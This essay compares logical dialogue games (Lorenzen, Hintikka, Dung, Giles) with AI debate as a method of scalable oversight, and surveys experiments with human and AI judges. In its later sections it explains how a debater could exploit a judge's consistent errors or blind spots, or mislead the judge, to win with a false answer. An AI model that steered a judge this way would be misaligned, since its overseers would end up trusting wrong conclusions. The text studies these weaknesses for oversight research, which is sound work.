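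Eloise can defend the thesis only with Abelard's help. He may have conceded that if God can perform any action, he can create any object. Eloise can then ask whether God can perform any action. Abelard must either agree, and so concede that God can create any object, or dispute the point and let her argue for it. She would gain nothing by challenging his beliefs, since she needs them as premises, and any facts she brought in herself would be irrelevant. If she wins, she has shown only that Abelard's beliefs commit him to the thesis, and nothing about God.

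Krabbe therefore separates the proponent's claims from the opponent's concessions, and prefers to say that the proponent questions a concession instead of attacking it. This also weakens Hodges's objection that an opponent who "attacks" an "if" statement by granting its first half is really helping the proponent. Krabbe agrees that this is true in a sense, but the players still have opposite aims.

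### A strategy with two branches

A formula is valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy, because the proponent can win a single play even when the formula is not valid. One example is a ∧ (a → a), which is not valid because a may be false. If the opponent asks for the second half, the opponent must then state a to attack a → a, and the proponent wins by repeating it. If the opponent asks for the first half, the proponent must state a before the opponent has, and loses.

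In the game for a → (b → a), the opponent never has a choice, so the one play above is a complete winning strategy. Usually the opponent has choices, and the strategy is then a tree. The tree below is a winning strategy for (¬a ∨ b) → (a → b), with P for the proponent and O for the opponent.

```
0   P   (¬a ∨ b) → (a → b)     thesis
1   O   ¬a ∨ b                 attacks 0
2   P   a → b                  answers 1
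3   O   a                      attacks 2
4   P   which one?             attacks 1
    |
    |-- 5   O   ¬a             answers 4
    |   6   P   a              attacks 5
    |
    |-- 5   O   b              answers 4
        6   P   b              answers 3
```

The proponent must answer the attack at move 3 with b, but may not state b before the opponent does. The proponent therefore leaves the attack unanswered and asks the opponent which half of ¬a ∨ b holds. If the opponent says ¬a, the proponent attacks it with a, which the opponent conceded at move 3, and the opponent has no defence. If the opponent says b, the proponent repeats b to answer the attack from move 3. The tree branches only where the opponent has a choice, because it includes only the strategy's move at each of the proponent's turns.

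The tree can have infinitely many branches when a statement contains "every". In "if nothing is P, then everything is not P", once the proponent has stated the second half, the opponent may pick any name, and the proponent's strategy needs a reply for each. But the replies all follow the same pattern, so we only need to draw the branch in which the opponent picks a name that neither player has used before. Nobody has conceded anything about that name, so a defence that succeeds for it will succeed for any other.

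### Winning strategies as proofs

Felscher proved in 1985 that the proponent has a winning strategy for a formula exactly when the formula is provable in intuitionistic logic. Alama (2013) notes in *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* that Lorenz had already claimed this result, but that his proof had gaps. Felscher's proof gives one procedure for turning any winning strategy into a proof in the sequent calculus, a standard system of formal proof, and another for turning any such proof into a winning strategy.

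A sequent is an expression such as A, B ⊢ C, which means that C follows from A and B. A proof in the sequent calculus is a tree of sequents. It has the sequent to be proved at the bottom and obvious ones, such as A ⊢ A, at the top. To translate a strategy, we stop the game each time the proponent is about to move. We write the opponent's statements on the left and the formula that the proponent owes on the right. The strategy above gives these sequents:

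| Position | Sequent |
|---|---|
| before move 0 | ⊢ (¬a ∨ b) → (a → b) |
| after move 1 | ¬a ∨ b ⊢ a → b |
| after move 3 | ¬a ∨ b, a ⊢ b |
| after move 5, if the opponent says ¬a | ¬a ∨ b, a, ¬a ⊢ b |
| after move 5, if the opponent says b | ¬a ∨ b, a, b ⊢ b |

The last two sequents are easy to prove. One has both a and ¬a among its assumptions, from which anything follows, and the other has b on both sides. Each sequent above them follows from those below it in the table, and the first is the thesis with no assumptions.

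Each of the proponent's moves corresponds to a rule of the calculus. An attack breaks up a formula on the left of the sequent, and a defence breaks up the one on the right. Each possible reply by the opponent corresponds to one premise of the rule. To turn a proof into a strategy, the proponent starts at the sequent to be proved and works back through the proof. The rule used at each step determines the proponent's next move, and the opponent's reply determines which premise to go to. The intuitionistic calculus allows only one formula on the right, which matches the rule that a player may answer only the latest open attack.

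Proofs in the usual sequent calculus don't match winning strategies exactly, because some of the calculus's rules have no counterpart in the game. In *Sequent Calculus, Dialogues, and Cut-Elimination*, Sørensen and Urzyczyn designed a calculus with one rule for the left side and one for the right, apart from a rule for using lemmas. For each logical word, they fill in these two rules with its attacks and defences. Once they remove some redundant steps, proofs without lemmas are "practically identical" to winning strategies. They work this out for classical logic without "every" and "some", and report that it carries over to intuitionistic logic with some adjustments.

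Felscher's theorem also implies that if the proponent has winning strategies for A and for "if A, then B", there is one for B, because intuitionistic proofs of A and of "if A, then B" can be combined into a proof of B. This is hard to show from the games themselves. In the game for "if A, then B", the opponent begins by conceding A, and the proponent may depend on that concession, which the opponent doesn't make in the game for B. Alama wanted to prove the result by combining the strategies directly, but for the classical version of the game he produced only a sketch that left the hardest case open.

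### Changing the structural rules

Felscher also found a simpler version of the game, in which the opponent may respond only to the proponent's most recent move. The proponent has winning strategies for exactly the same formulas as before, even though the opponent has fewer options.

Other rule changes cause problems. Lorenzen and Lorenz considered a "strict" rule that let the proponent make only one attack, against the opponent's last statement. Stachow judges it too restrictive in *On a game theoretic approach to a scientific language* (1981). Alama wanted a logic between intuitionistic and classical logic, so he tried relaxing the formal rule to let the proponent assert an atomic statement once the opponent had asserted either it or its negation. But the proponent can then win ¬p → p in two moves: the opponent attacks by asserting ¬p, and the proponent answers p.

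Alama's oddest example comes from a game that allows second answers and lets the opponent respond to earlier moves. The proponent has a winning strategy for p → ¬¬p, but not for the same formula with "p and p" in place of p. In an ordinary logic, a valid formula stays valid whatever replaces its atomic statements. The problem disappears if the opponent may respond only to the latest move, though this effect is not obvious from the rule itself. Alama concluded that logicians lack a general account of how changes to the rules affect which formulas are valid.

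Some plays never end under Felscher's rules, such as one over the claim "if not everything fails to be P, then something is P". The opponent grants the first half. The proponent cannot yet give an example, so she attacks by stating that everything fails to be P. The opponent picks a name t, the proponent states "not P(t)", and the opponent attacks with P(t). The proponent now has an example, but she may only answer the latest attack, which has no defence. She can only repeat her attack on the opponent's first statement, and this can go on forever.

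Lorenz's definition of a proposition requires every play to end. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player therefore begins by choosing a number, the opponent first, and may attack the same statement at most that many times. Every play then has a winner, and anyone can see who it is. Finding out who has a winning strategy can still be impossible, because no computer program can determine the validity of all formulas containing "every" and "some".

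Changing the rules of the game can change the resulting logic, and logicians have made use of this. Fermüller (2021), in *Connecting Sequent Calculi with Lorenzen-Style Dialogue Games*, describes how a method for justifying intuitionistic logic became a way of studying many different logics. In games for "necessarily" and "possibly", for example, every statement belongs to a context, which works like a possible situation. In the basic version, the proponent may move only to contexts the opponent has already chosen, much as the formal rule limits atomic statements. Relaxing this limit in different ways gives different logics of necessity.

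### Lorenzen and Hintikka compared

Saarinen (1981), in *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics*, says the two games differ mainly in what they define. Hintikka's game defines truth in a structure, and a formula is valid if Eloise has a winning strategy in every structure. Her strategy may change from one structure to another. For "a or not a", she chooses a in structures where a is true and "not a" in the rest. Lorenzen's game defines validity directly. Its proponent has no structure to consult and needs a single strategy that works regardless of the facts.

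Hintikka complained that Lorenzen's dialogues were parlour games. The players in Hintikka's own games search the world for objects, while Lorenzen's only exchange words and names. Saarinen thinks this description is fair and calls the dialogues a "half-semantic proof procedure", because they show which formulas are valid but not what makes a particular sentence true. He does not regard this as a defect, because defining validity through structures means considering every possible structure, including infinite ones, and the dialogues avoid this.

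The games also differ in whether they treat both players alike. Eloise and Abelard follow the same rules and exchange roles whenever they reach a "not". Lorenzen's players keep their roles throughout, and Saarinen lists three ways the classical version of the game treats them unequally. Only the proponent has to obey the formal rule, only the proponent may repeat attacks and defences, and a play that goes on forever counts against the proponent. The same statement can therefore have different consequences depending on who makes it. For example, the opponent can attack the proponent's "not a" at once by stating a, but the proponent can attack the opponent's "not a" this way only if the opponent has already conceded a.

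Because of these unequal duties, a failed defence in Lorenzen's game shows only that the thesis does not hold by logic alone. In Hintikka's game, if Eloise has no winning strategy for a sentence, she has one for its negation. Lorenzen's proponent, by contrast, has no winning strategy for either a → b or ¬(a → b), since neither is valid.

### The roles in AI debate

AI debate has no proponent or opponent in Lorenzen's sense. In the holiday example, Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Both make claims about the world, either may be right, and the rules give neither a heavier burden of proof. If Alice were the proponent and had to obey the formal rule, she could mention the passport only if Bob had mentioned it first. Bob would have no reason to do so, and she would lose even if Alaska were clearly better, because no rule of logic favours Alaska. The same would happen to Bob if he were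 the proponent.

Bob also has more to defend than Lorenzen's opponent does. He cannot just point out that Alice has failed to prove her case, because the judge has to choose between them and his own answer may be worse. A game with a critic, like the one Kenton and colleagues used to train a model on mathematics problems, is closer to Lorenzen's in that one side proposes a solution and the other attacks it. But the critic's objection that a step is wrong is still a claim of fact, and somebody has to judge whether it is correct.

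Debaters in AI debate, like players under the formal rule, save a great deal of work by not arguing about points they both accept. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob disputed only one of Alice's two figures at each step, so the judge never had to check the other. In Lorenzen's game, once the opponent has stated a, the proponent can use it and neither player can question it.

However, agreement has different consequences in the two games. Lorenzen's opponent concedes *a* only for the sake of argument, and *a* can be false without harm because a winning strategy shows only that the thesis holds whenever the concessions do. The judge in an AI debate treats an undisputed claim as true. This is reasonable if the other debater would have noticed a mistake and gained by exposing it, but less safe if both debaters share a false belief, which may often happen when one network argues both sides.

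## Games with arguments that can be defeated

If Lorenzen's proponent can always defend a formula, no later information can change that. Few conclusions outside logic and mathematics are so secure. A doctor may have good reasons to prescribe a drug but decide against it after learning that the patient is allergic, even though none of those reasons was false. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, or non-monotonic, because new information can force us to withdraw a conclusion.

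Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a simple mathematical form to arguments that can be defeated. He started from the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and tried to define exactly what having the last word means. He knew the older games; his paper opens with a quotation from Hintikka and credits Lorenzen and Lorenz with showing that classical logic can be treated as a dialogue game.

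### Arguments as points, attacks as arrows

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. We can draw it as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Dung ignores the internal structure of arguments and judges them only by the attacks between them, whereas Lorenzen's particle rules break a statement into its parts.

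A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, the set contains something that attacks that attacker. In a finite graph, we find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of arguments to accept, in rounds:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The holiday example from the 2018 debate paper has four arguments:

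| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Go to Alaska. | nothing |
| B | Go to Bali, which is warmer. | A |
| M | The passport won't arrive in time for Bali. | B |
| E | The expedited service takes only two weeks. | M |

B attacks A but not the other way round, because the judge in the example prefers somewhere warm. Each new argument reverses the verdict:

| Arguments so far | Accepted in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Verdict |
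|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | none | Alaska |
| A, B | B | none | Bali |
| A, B, M | M | A | Alaska |
| A, B, M, E | E | B | Bali |

In the last row, nothing attacks E, so we accept it. E attacks M, the only attacker of B, so we accept B too. If Alice could reply that the flight leaves in ten days, the verdict would change back to Alaska. Having the last word means having an argument that nobody can answer, rather than simply speaking last. If the debate stopped after three statements, the verdict would be Alaska only because Bob had run out of turns.

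### The matching game

Caminada, in *Strong Admissibility Revisited*, gives the rules of a two-player game for the grounded extension:

- The proponent begins by stating the argument in dispute.
- Every later move attacks the move just before it.
- The proponent may not repeat an argument, but the opponent may.
- A player who cannot move loses.

When all four holiday arguments are available, a proponent of Bali states B, the opponent answers with M, the proponent answers with E, and the opponent has no reply. A proponent of Alaska states A, the opponent answers with B, the proponent answers with M, and the opponent answers with E. The proponent then has no reply and loses.

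An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it. Any attacker of an argument in the extension is itself attacked by an argument that entered in an earlier round, and the proponent wins by always replying with such an argument. The round number falls with each of the proponent's moves, so the proponent never repeats an argument and eventually reaches one from round 1, which the opponent cannot attack.

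Conversely, suppose the proponent has a winning strategy. Since the opponent may repeat arguments, every play ends with an argument of the proponent's that has no attackers. These arguments enter the extension in round 1. We then work backwards. If the extension already contains the proponent's reply to every attack on an argument, those replies defend the argument, so it enters too.

The proponent's strategy has to cover every attack the opponent could make. Suppose it is also the rainy season in Bali, and nobody can answer that objection. An opponent who brings up the passport loses when the proponent cites the expedited service, but one who brings up the rain wins. B is therefore outside the grounded extension, even though its proponent can win a play.

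In *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, Caminada closes this gap by letting the opponent return to earlier points. The opponent can also concede an argument or withdraw an objection. In the original holiday example, the proponent claims B, the opponent raises M and the proponent claims E. The opponent then concedes E, withdraws M and concedes B. One win by the proponent is now enough to prove that the argument is in the grounded extension, but a loss doesn't prove that it is outside, because the proponent may have chosen a bad reply.

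This version is also shorter, taking two moves for each argument discussed (six in this case) if the proponent plays well. The older game can need exponentially many moves, according to the journal version of *Strong admissibility revisited*. Caminada designed the new game so that people could raise objections to a computer program's advice and see whether the program could answer them.

### When neither argument prevails

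Dung's standard example of a deadlock concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One argument is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so there is no unattacked argument to accept in round 1, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines a less cautious standard, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together defend every member of the set. This example has two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

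In the game, if the proponent states the Quaker argument, the opponent replies with the Republican one. Only the Quaker argument attacks the Republican one, and the proponent may not use it again, so the proponent loses. A proponent who starts with the Republican argument loses in the same way. The rules therefore treat an undecided argument like a defeated one. *The Skeptic's Argumentation Game*, by Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, separates the two cases with a game in which one player tries to show that an argument is defeated and the other tries to show that it is accepted. If neither player has a winning strategy, the result is a draw and the argument is undecided.

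A further argument can break the deadlock. Dung imagines representatives of two countries at war arguing about who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government does not recognise his, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. These arguments attack each other. The first speaker then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. This argument attacks the reply and nothing attacks it, so it enters in round 1 and the first speaker's original complaint enters in round 2.

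If the judge had no preference for warmth and could not rank Bali and Alaska, the debate would be deadlocked. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater should be able to win by pointing out the deadlock. Alice could argue that the two places are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, not even one the judge cannot compare with it.

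The idea extends to questions that a debate is too short to settle. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 moves to debate who would win a long board game, and Alice says that 100 moves are not enough to settle the question. They play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that she was wrong.

In Dung's theory, "undecided" follows from the graph, and nobody has to argue for it. In AI debate, "undecided" is a claim that can win or lose. Irving and colleagues insist on this because debate would be useless if a debater could plead ignorance on every question. They also worry that Alice could give a definite answer when she should plead ignorance, and that Bob could not win by pointing this out. Users might not notice this problem, although they would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time.

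The graph also shows uncertainty only when known arguments are deadlocked, not when an argument is missing. An argument that nobody has thought to attack counts as accepted, so the answer is "Bali", with no sign of doubt, until somebody remembers the passport.

### Where the arguments come from

Caminada's games start from a finished graph, and given that graph, we can find the answer without a game. *Winning by Numbers* describes an algorithm that computes the grounded extension in time proportional to the size of the graph. AI debaters have no such graph and have to think of the arguments themselves, a difference that *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) also points out.

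Logicians have studied games in which the graph grows as the players speak. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi, 2023) describes a programming language in which agents add and remove arguments and attacks in a shared graph, and check whether an argument currently stands. *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (Modgil) describes dialogues in which each participant builds arguments from private beliefs and from what others have already said. Modgil suggests that people and AI systems could use such dialogues to reason about ethical questions together, so that human values inform the AI's decisions.

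The winner of such a dialogue matches the grounded extension only under what Modgil calls logically perfect play, in which the participants put forward every permitted argument that can be built from the public statements. Even then, the result depends only on what they have said. If Alice knows about the passport and keeps quiet, Bali wins. AI debate gives her a reason to mention it, but that doesn't help if neither debater knows about it.

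Someone also has to decide which arguments attack which. Lorenzen's particle rules settle this in advance, but no rule determines whether a late passport really excludes Bali. *Rashomon Memory* (2026), a design for an AI agent's memory, leaves the decision to a language model. Several "perspectives" propose answers to a query, and the model is instructed to let them attack one another only for a genuine reason. The same three perspectives produced zero, two, three and six attacks on four different queries. With six attacks, each perspective attacked both of the others, and the grounded extension was empty. A model that allows attacks too readily can produce the same deadlock on any question.

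### Evidence that adds up

A single unanswered attack keeps an argument out of the grounded extension, however many other arguments support the same conclusion. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) notes that extension-based theories either accept a set of arguments or do not.

AI debate has a similar feature by design. Irving and colleagues say that a debater need only refute one of the opponent's points, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. The rule for AI debate lets a short exchange stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments, and the theory still relies on this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debaters who zoom in on individual flaws until the remaining question is simple enough for a human to judge.

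Rejecting an argument because of one flaw works well for a count of prime numbers, where one wrong figure makes the total wrong. It works less well for a medical diagnosis based on several weak signs, since the diagnosis may be right even if one of the signs is misleading. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They expected this approach to need testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

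Some argumentation theorists use numbers instead. They give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and allow support as well as attack. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, use a formula of this kind called DF-QuAD. If a claim starts with strength b and has supporters of strength s₁, …, sₙ but no attackers, its final strength is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ).

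Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has three supporters of strength 0.4. One supporter alone raises it to 0.70, and all three raise it to about 0.89. If an opponent completely refutes one of them, the claim falls only to 0.82. However, the formula uses only the supporters' strengths, so three reports copied from one source count as much as three independent ones.

### Language models and argument graphs

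*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models handle arguments that can be defeated. It uses 1,440 generated problems of twelve kinds, each with explicit premises and rules from which to build arguments. In some, the model must decide which claims stand, while in others it must overturn or rescue a claim. A program works out the consequences of each answer, so no human or AI has to judge it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% of the problems, with 57.5% on the five simplest levels and 35.0% on the five most complex. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with the program's verdicts as rewards raised its success rate on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%.

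Han and colleagues tested whether argument graphs help models make decisions. They used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of human disputes, such as online debates, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. For each speaker, a language model wrote an argument for or against the proposed answer, then wrote further arguments supporting or attacking those. The model rated every argument, and the DF-QuAD method combined the ratings.

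| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.38% |
| Separate decision model alone | 76.99% |
| Graph, with every answer starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Graph, starting from the decision model's estimate | 78.41% |
| Language model that reads the same graph and estimate | 75.07% |

The graph added little unless it started from a good guess. Where the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Calculating the result from the graph worked better than showing it to a language model and asking for a verdict. The correct answer in these tests is the side that won, so the scores don't measure whether graphs favour the side that was right.

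Their fact-checking experiments come closer to that question. Each retrieved passage is an argument, and if two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. A language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and the grounded extension. One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the article below it, vomiting caused the hole. The article had the higher credibility score, 0.62 against 0.40, so it attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered "no". It had answered "yes" without the scores and the grounded extension.

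With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73% of the questions in one dataset, 82% in another and 93.5% in the third. On the first dataset, the method raised accuracy from 78.23% to 80.33%. On the third, with five passages per question, it lowered accuracy from 84.42% to 81.00% when Han and colleagues used it for every question. When they used it only where the grounded extension excluded at least one passage, accuracy rose to 87.50%. Their graphs also cannot represent a deadlock like the one in the Nixon example, because if two contradictory passages have equal credibility, neither attacks the other, and the grounded extension may include both.

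Other systems give a model more power over the result. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a separate model scores every challenge and rebuttal for logic and ethics, without seeing the personas assigned to the debaters. *ARGORA* (2026) turns a discussion among several models into graphs with graded strengths, which lets users trace the claims that produced the outcome. It also gets a separate verdict from another model, and may override the graph if the two differ.

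## Who decides the simplest claims

Hintikka's and Lorenzen's games break a claim into smaller ones until only atomic statements remain. The debate about prime numbers ended with one, "15 is prime". In Hintikka's game, the structure makes this statement false regardless of what the players do. Lorenzen's formal rule avoids the question of whether such statements are true by letting only the opponent introduce them. In the debate, the judge checks the statement by division.

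### Material dialogues

Lorenzen and Lorenz also studied games that end in a check of this kind. Logicians call them material dialogues, because the content of the atomic statements matters as well as the form of the thesis. The players can dispute an atomic statement, and they settle the dispute by a procedure both accept. The 1958 game with the signs + and ○ already worked this way, since both players could see whether each step in making a string followed the rules.

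Lorenz's definition of a proposition requires every play to end with a winner. His term for this, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "dialogue-definite". An atomic statement has no parts for players to argue about, so the play can end only if they share some way of checking it. "Bali is more fun than Alaska" fails this requirement unless the players first agree on what counts as fun.

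The requirement is weaker than it may look. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the opponent picks 28 and the proponent answers 5 + 23, arithmetic settles the play. Arithmetic will also settle any other play about the claim, whether or not anyone can prove the claim itself. Lorenz reserved the term "value-definite" for propositions that, roughly, some method can show to be true or false.

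### Giles's betting game

Arithmetic gives everyone the same answer every time, but most evidence is less reliable. In 1974 Robin Giles, who was studying reasoning in physics, replaced the agreed check with a bet. *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic*, by Fermüller and Metcalfe, sets out the rules precisely. Each atomic statement p is a prediction that a certain experiment will succeed. The experiment may succeed one time and fail the next, but its probability of failure, called the risk of p and written ⟨p⟩, stays the same. A player who asserts p pays the other player €1 if the experiment fails. Asserting p twice means running the experiment twice and perhaps paying twice.

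The players break down compound statements by Lorenzen's rules, with one change: a player may decline to attack a statement such as "if A, then B", which removes it from the game. The same rules bind both players, and neither has to obey the formal rule. When only atomic statements remain, say p₁, …, pₘ from the opponent and q₁, …, qₙ from the proponent, the proponent's expected loss in euros is

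(⟨q₁⟩ + … + ⟨qₙ⟩) − (⟨p₁⟩ + … + ⟨pₘ⟩).

The proponent wins if this number is zero or less.

Suppose p fails with probability 0.2 and q with probability 0.5, and the proponent asserts "if p, then q". If the opponent attacks by asserting p, the proponent must assert q. The proponent then expects to pay €0.50 and receive €0.20, a net loss of €0.30. If the opponent declines to attack, nobody pays. The opponent does better by attacking, so the assertion costs the proponent €0.30 on average.

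This number has a meaning in a logic that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed, in which truth values range from 0 for "false" to 1 for "true". If p has the value v(p) and q the value v(q), "if p, then q" has the value

min(1, 1 − v(p) + v(q)).

Here p succeeds with probability 0.8 and q with probability 0.5. Taking these probabilities as truth values gives the whole statement the value 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is 1 minus the expected loss. The same relation holds for other statements. For "if q, then p", an attack would cost the opponent €0.30 on average, so the opponent doesn't attack. The expected loss is then zero and the truth value is 1. Giles found that a formula is valid in Łukasiewicz's logic exactly when the proponent can avoid an expected loss whatever the risks are. Fermüller (2022) notes that Giles later promoted the game as a way to give "tangible meaning" to fuzzy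 logic, which deals with vague statements.

The value 0.7 differs from the probability that "if p, then q" is true in the classical sense. If the two experiments are independent, p succeeds and q fails with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the classical statement is true with probability 0.6. In the game, the proponent also gains a euro when p fails and q succeeds, which happens 10% of the time and reduces the average loss from €0.40 to €0.30. The truth value reflects this average loss.

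"A or not A" is not valid in this game either. Fermüller and Metcalfe treat "not p" as "if p, then ⊥", where ⊥ is a statement that always fails. Suppose p fails half the time. A proponent who chooses p expects to lose €0.50. A proponent who chooses "not p" has to assert ⊥ after the opponent asserts p, so they pay €1 and expect to get €0.50 back. The expected loss is €0.50 either way, because the proponent has to choose before seeing the result of the experiment.

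Winning depends on the expected payments, not on the results of the experiments. If both players assert p, neither expects a loss, even though the experiment for p may fail in the proponent's run and succeed in the opponent's. Fermüller and Metcalfe also combine the proponent's winning strategies for all possible risks into a single object and show that it corresponds to a formal proof, much as Felscher did for Lorenzen's game. In *On semantic games for Łukasiewicz logic*, Fermüller and Majer instead present the game as one of several ways to extend Hintikka's game to truth values between 0 and 1.

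Giles's game is the closest of the older games to a debate in which the evidence is uncertain and the debaters have something to lose. Players pay in proportion to the weakness of their evidence, whereas in Dung's theory one unanswered attack defeats an argument completely. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, which has a similar purpose to Giles's payments.

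Łukasiewicz's logic also has two kinds of "and", and the difference matters for AI debate. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a risk of 0.05. If the opponent chooses one step for the proponent to assert, as in Lorenzen's rule, the expected loss is €0.05. Under the stronger "and", the risks add up (to at most 1), so the expected loss is €0.50. AI debate usually works like Lorenzen's rule, following a single disputed step. A judge who is 95% sure of that step may then accept a conclusion that needs all ten, although ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be correct, are all correct only about 60% of the time.

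Nothing the players say in the dialogue game can change an experiment's probability of failure. AI debate differs because its final test is to ask the judge. The risk of a statement is then the probability that the judge will reject it, which the debaters can change by arguing well or by misleading the judge.

### How one wrong verdict can decide a debate

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says methods like debate aim to reduce hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". In the theory, as Hilton and Irving describe it in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a program runs the debate and asks a person the simple questions at the ends of the argument's branches. The person's answers may vary at random and may also be consistently wrong on some questions.

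Random errors are fairly harmless. If a judge answers a simple question correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is correct about 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by averaging eight verdicts from their judge model on each debate. Also, when a debate follows one branch to its end, the judge answers only one of the possible final questions, so errors it would make on the others don't affect the result.

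Consistent errors are much worse. A judge who is right about 15 of the 16 numbers (94%) but wrongly believes that 15 is prime lets Alice win with a false total. Alice also loses if she gives the true total of six, because Bob can keep disputing the part of the range that contains 15 until she has to say that 15 is not prime, which the judge rejects. If both sides play their best, the judge gets both debates wrong, and asking the judge again doesn't help.

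A judge's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the questions a skilled debater would choose. Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can likewise steer towards human judges' "cognitive blind spots".

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. The adviser typically defends the wrong answer half the time. The early experiments used questions about long texts, apart from Irving and colleagues' 2018 test, which used an image classifier as judge. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not help human judges. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not.

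Akbir Khan and others kept the hidden text in 2024 but used language models as debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive helped the judges further. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested weak models as judges on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden information to reveal, debate was not consistently better than asking the judge the question directly. Part of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which is easier than helping the judge evaluate it.

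Some of the human judges may also have known things that the models did not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concluded that such knowledge probably contributed to the results. This advantage shrinks as models improve. The paper's survey of earlier work includes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed with a consultant more often when the consultant was a stronger model, and became less accurate as a result.

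Other experiments have tested whether debate can correct what judges already believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

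Carro and colleagues chose little-known developments in science and technology as topics. They arranged for about half their judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The AI judges in the table had no beliefs added to their instructions.

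| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who heard a single consultant did not improve, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is large, but human judges still ended up only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the AI judges probably knew the facts already and had little to gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in capability and Gemma was too far below them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not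 vary the capability gap directly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a more specific explanation. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed an answer, and a copy of it, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The score below averages the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that accepted everything would do badly.

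| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage. Those judges also checked the answer far less often with a critic than without one, and tended to report only that the critic disagreed. Useful critics gave the judge something to check, such as an input for which the program gives the wrong output. A judge who works through that input is checking a claim directly, as the players of a material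 dialogue do.

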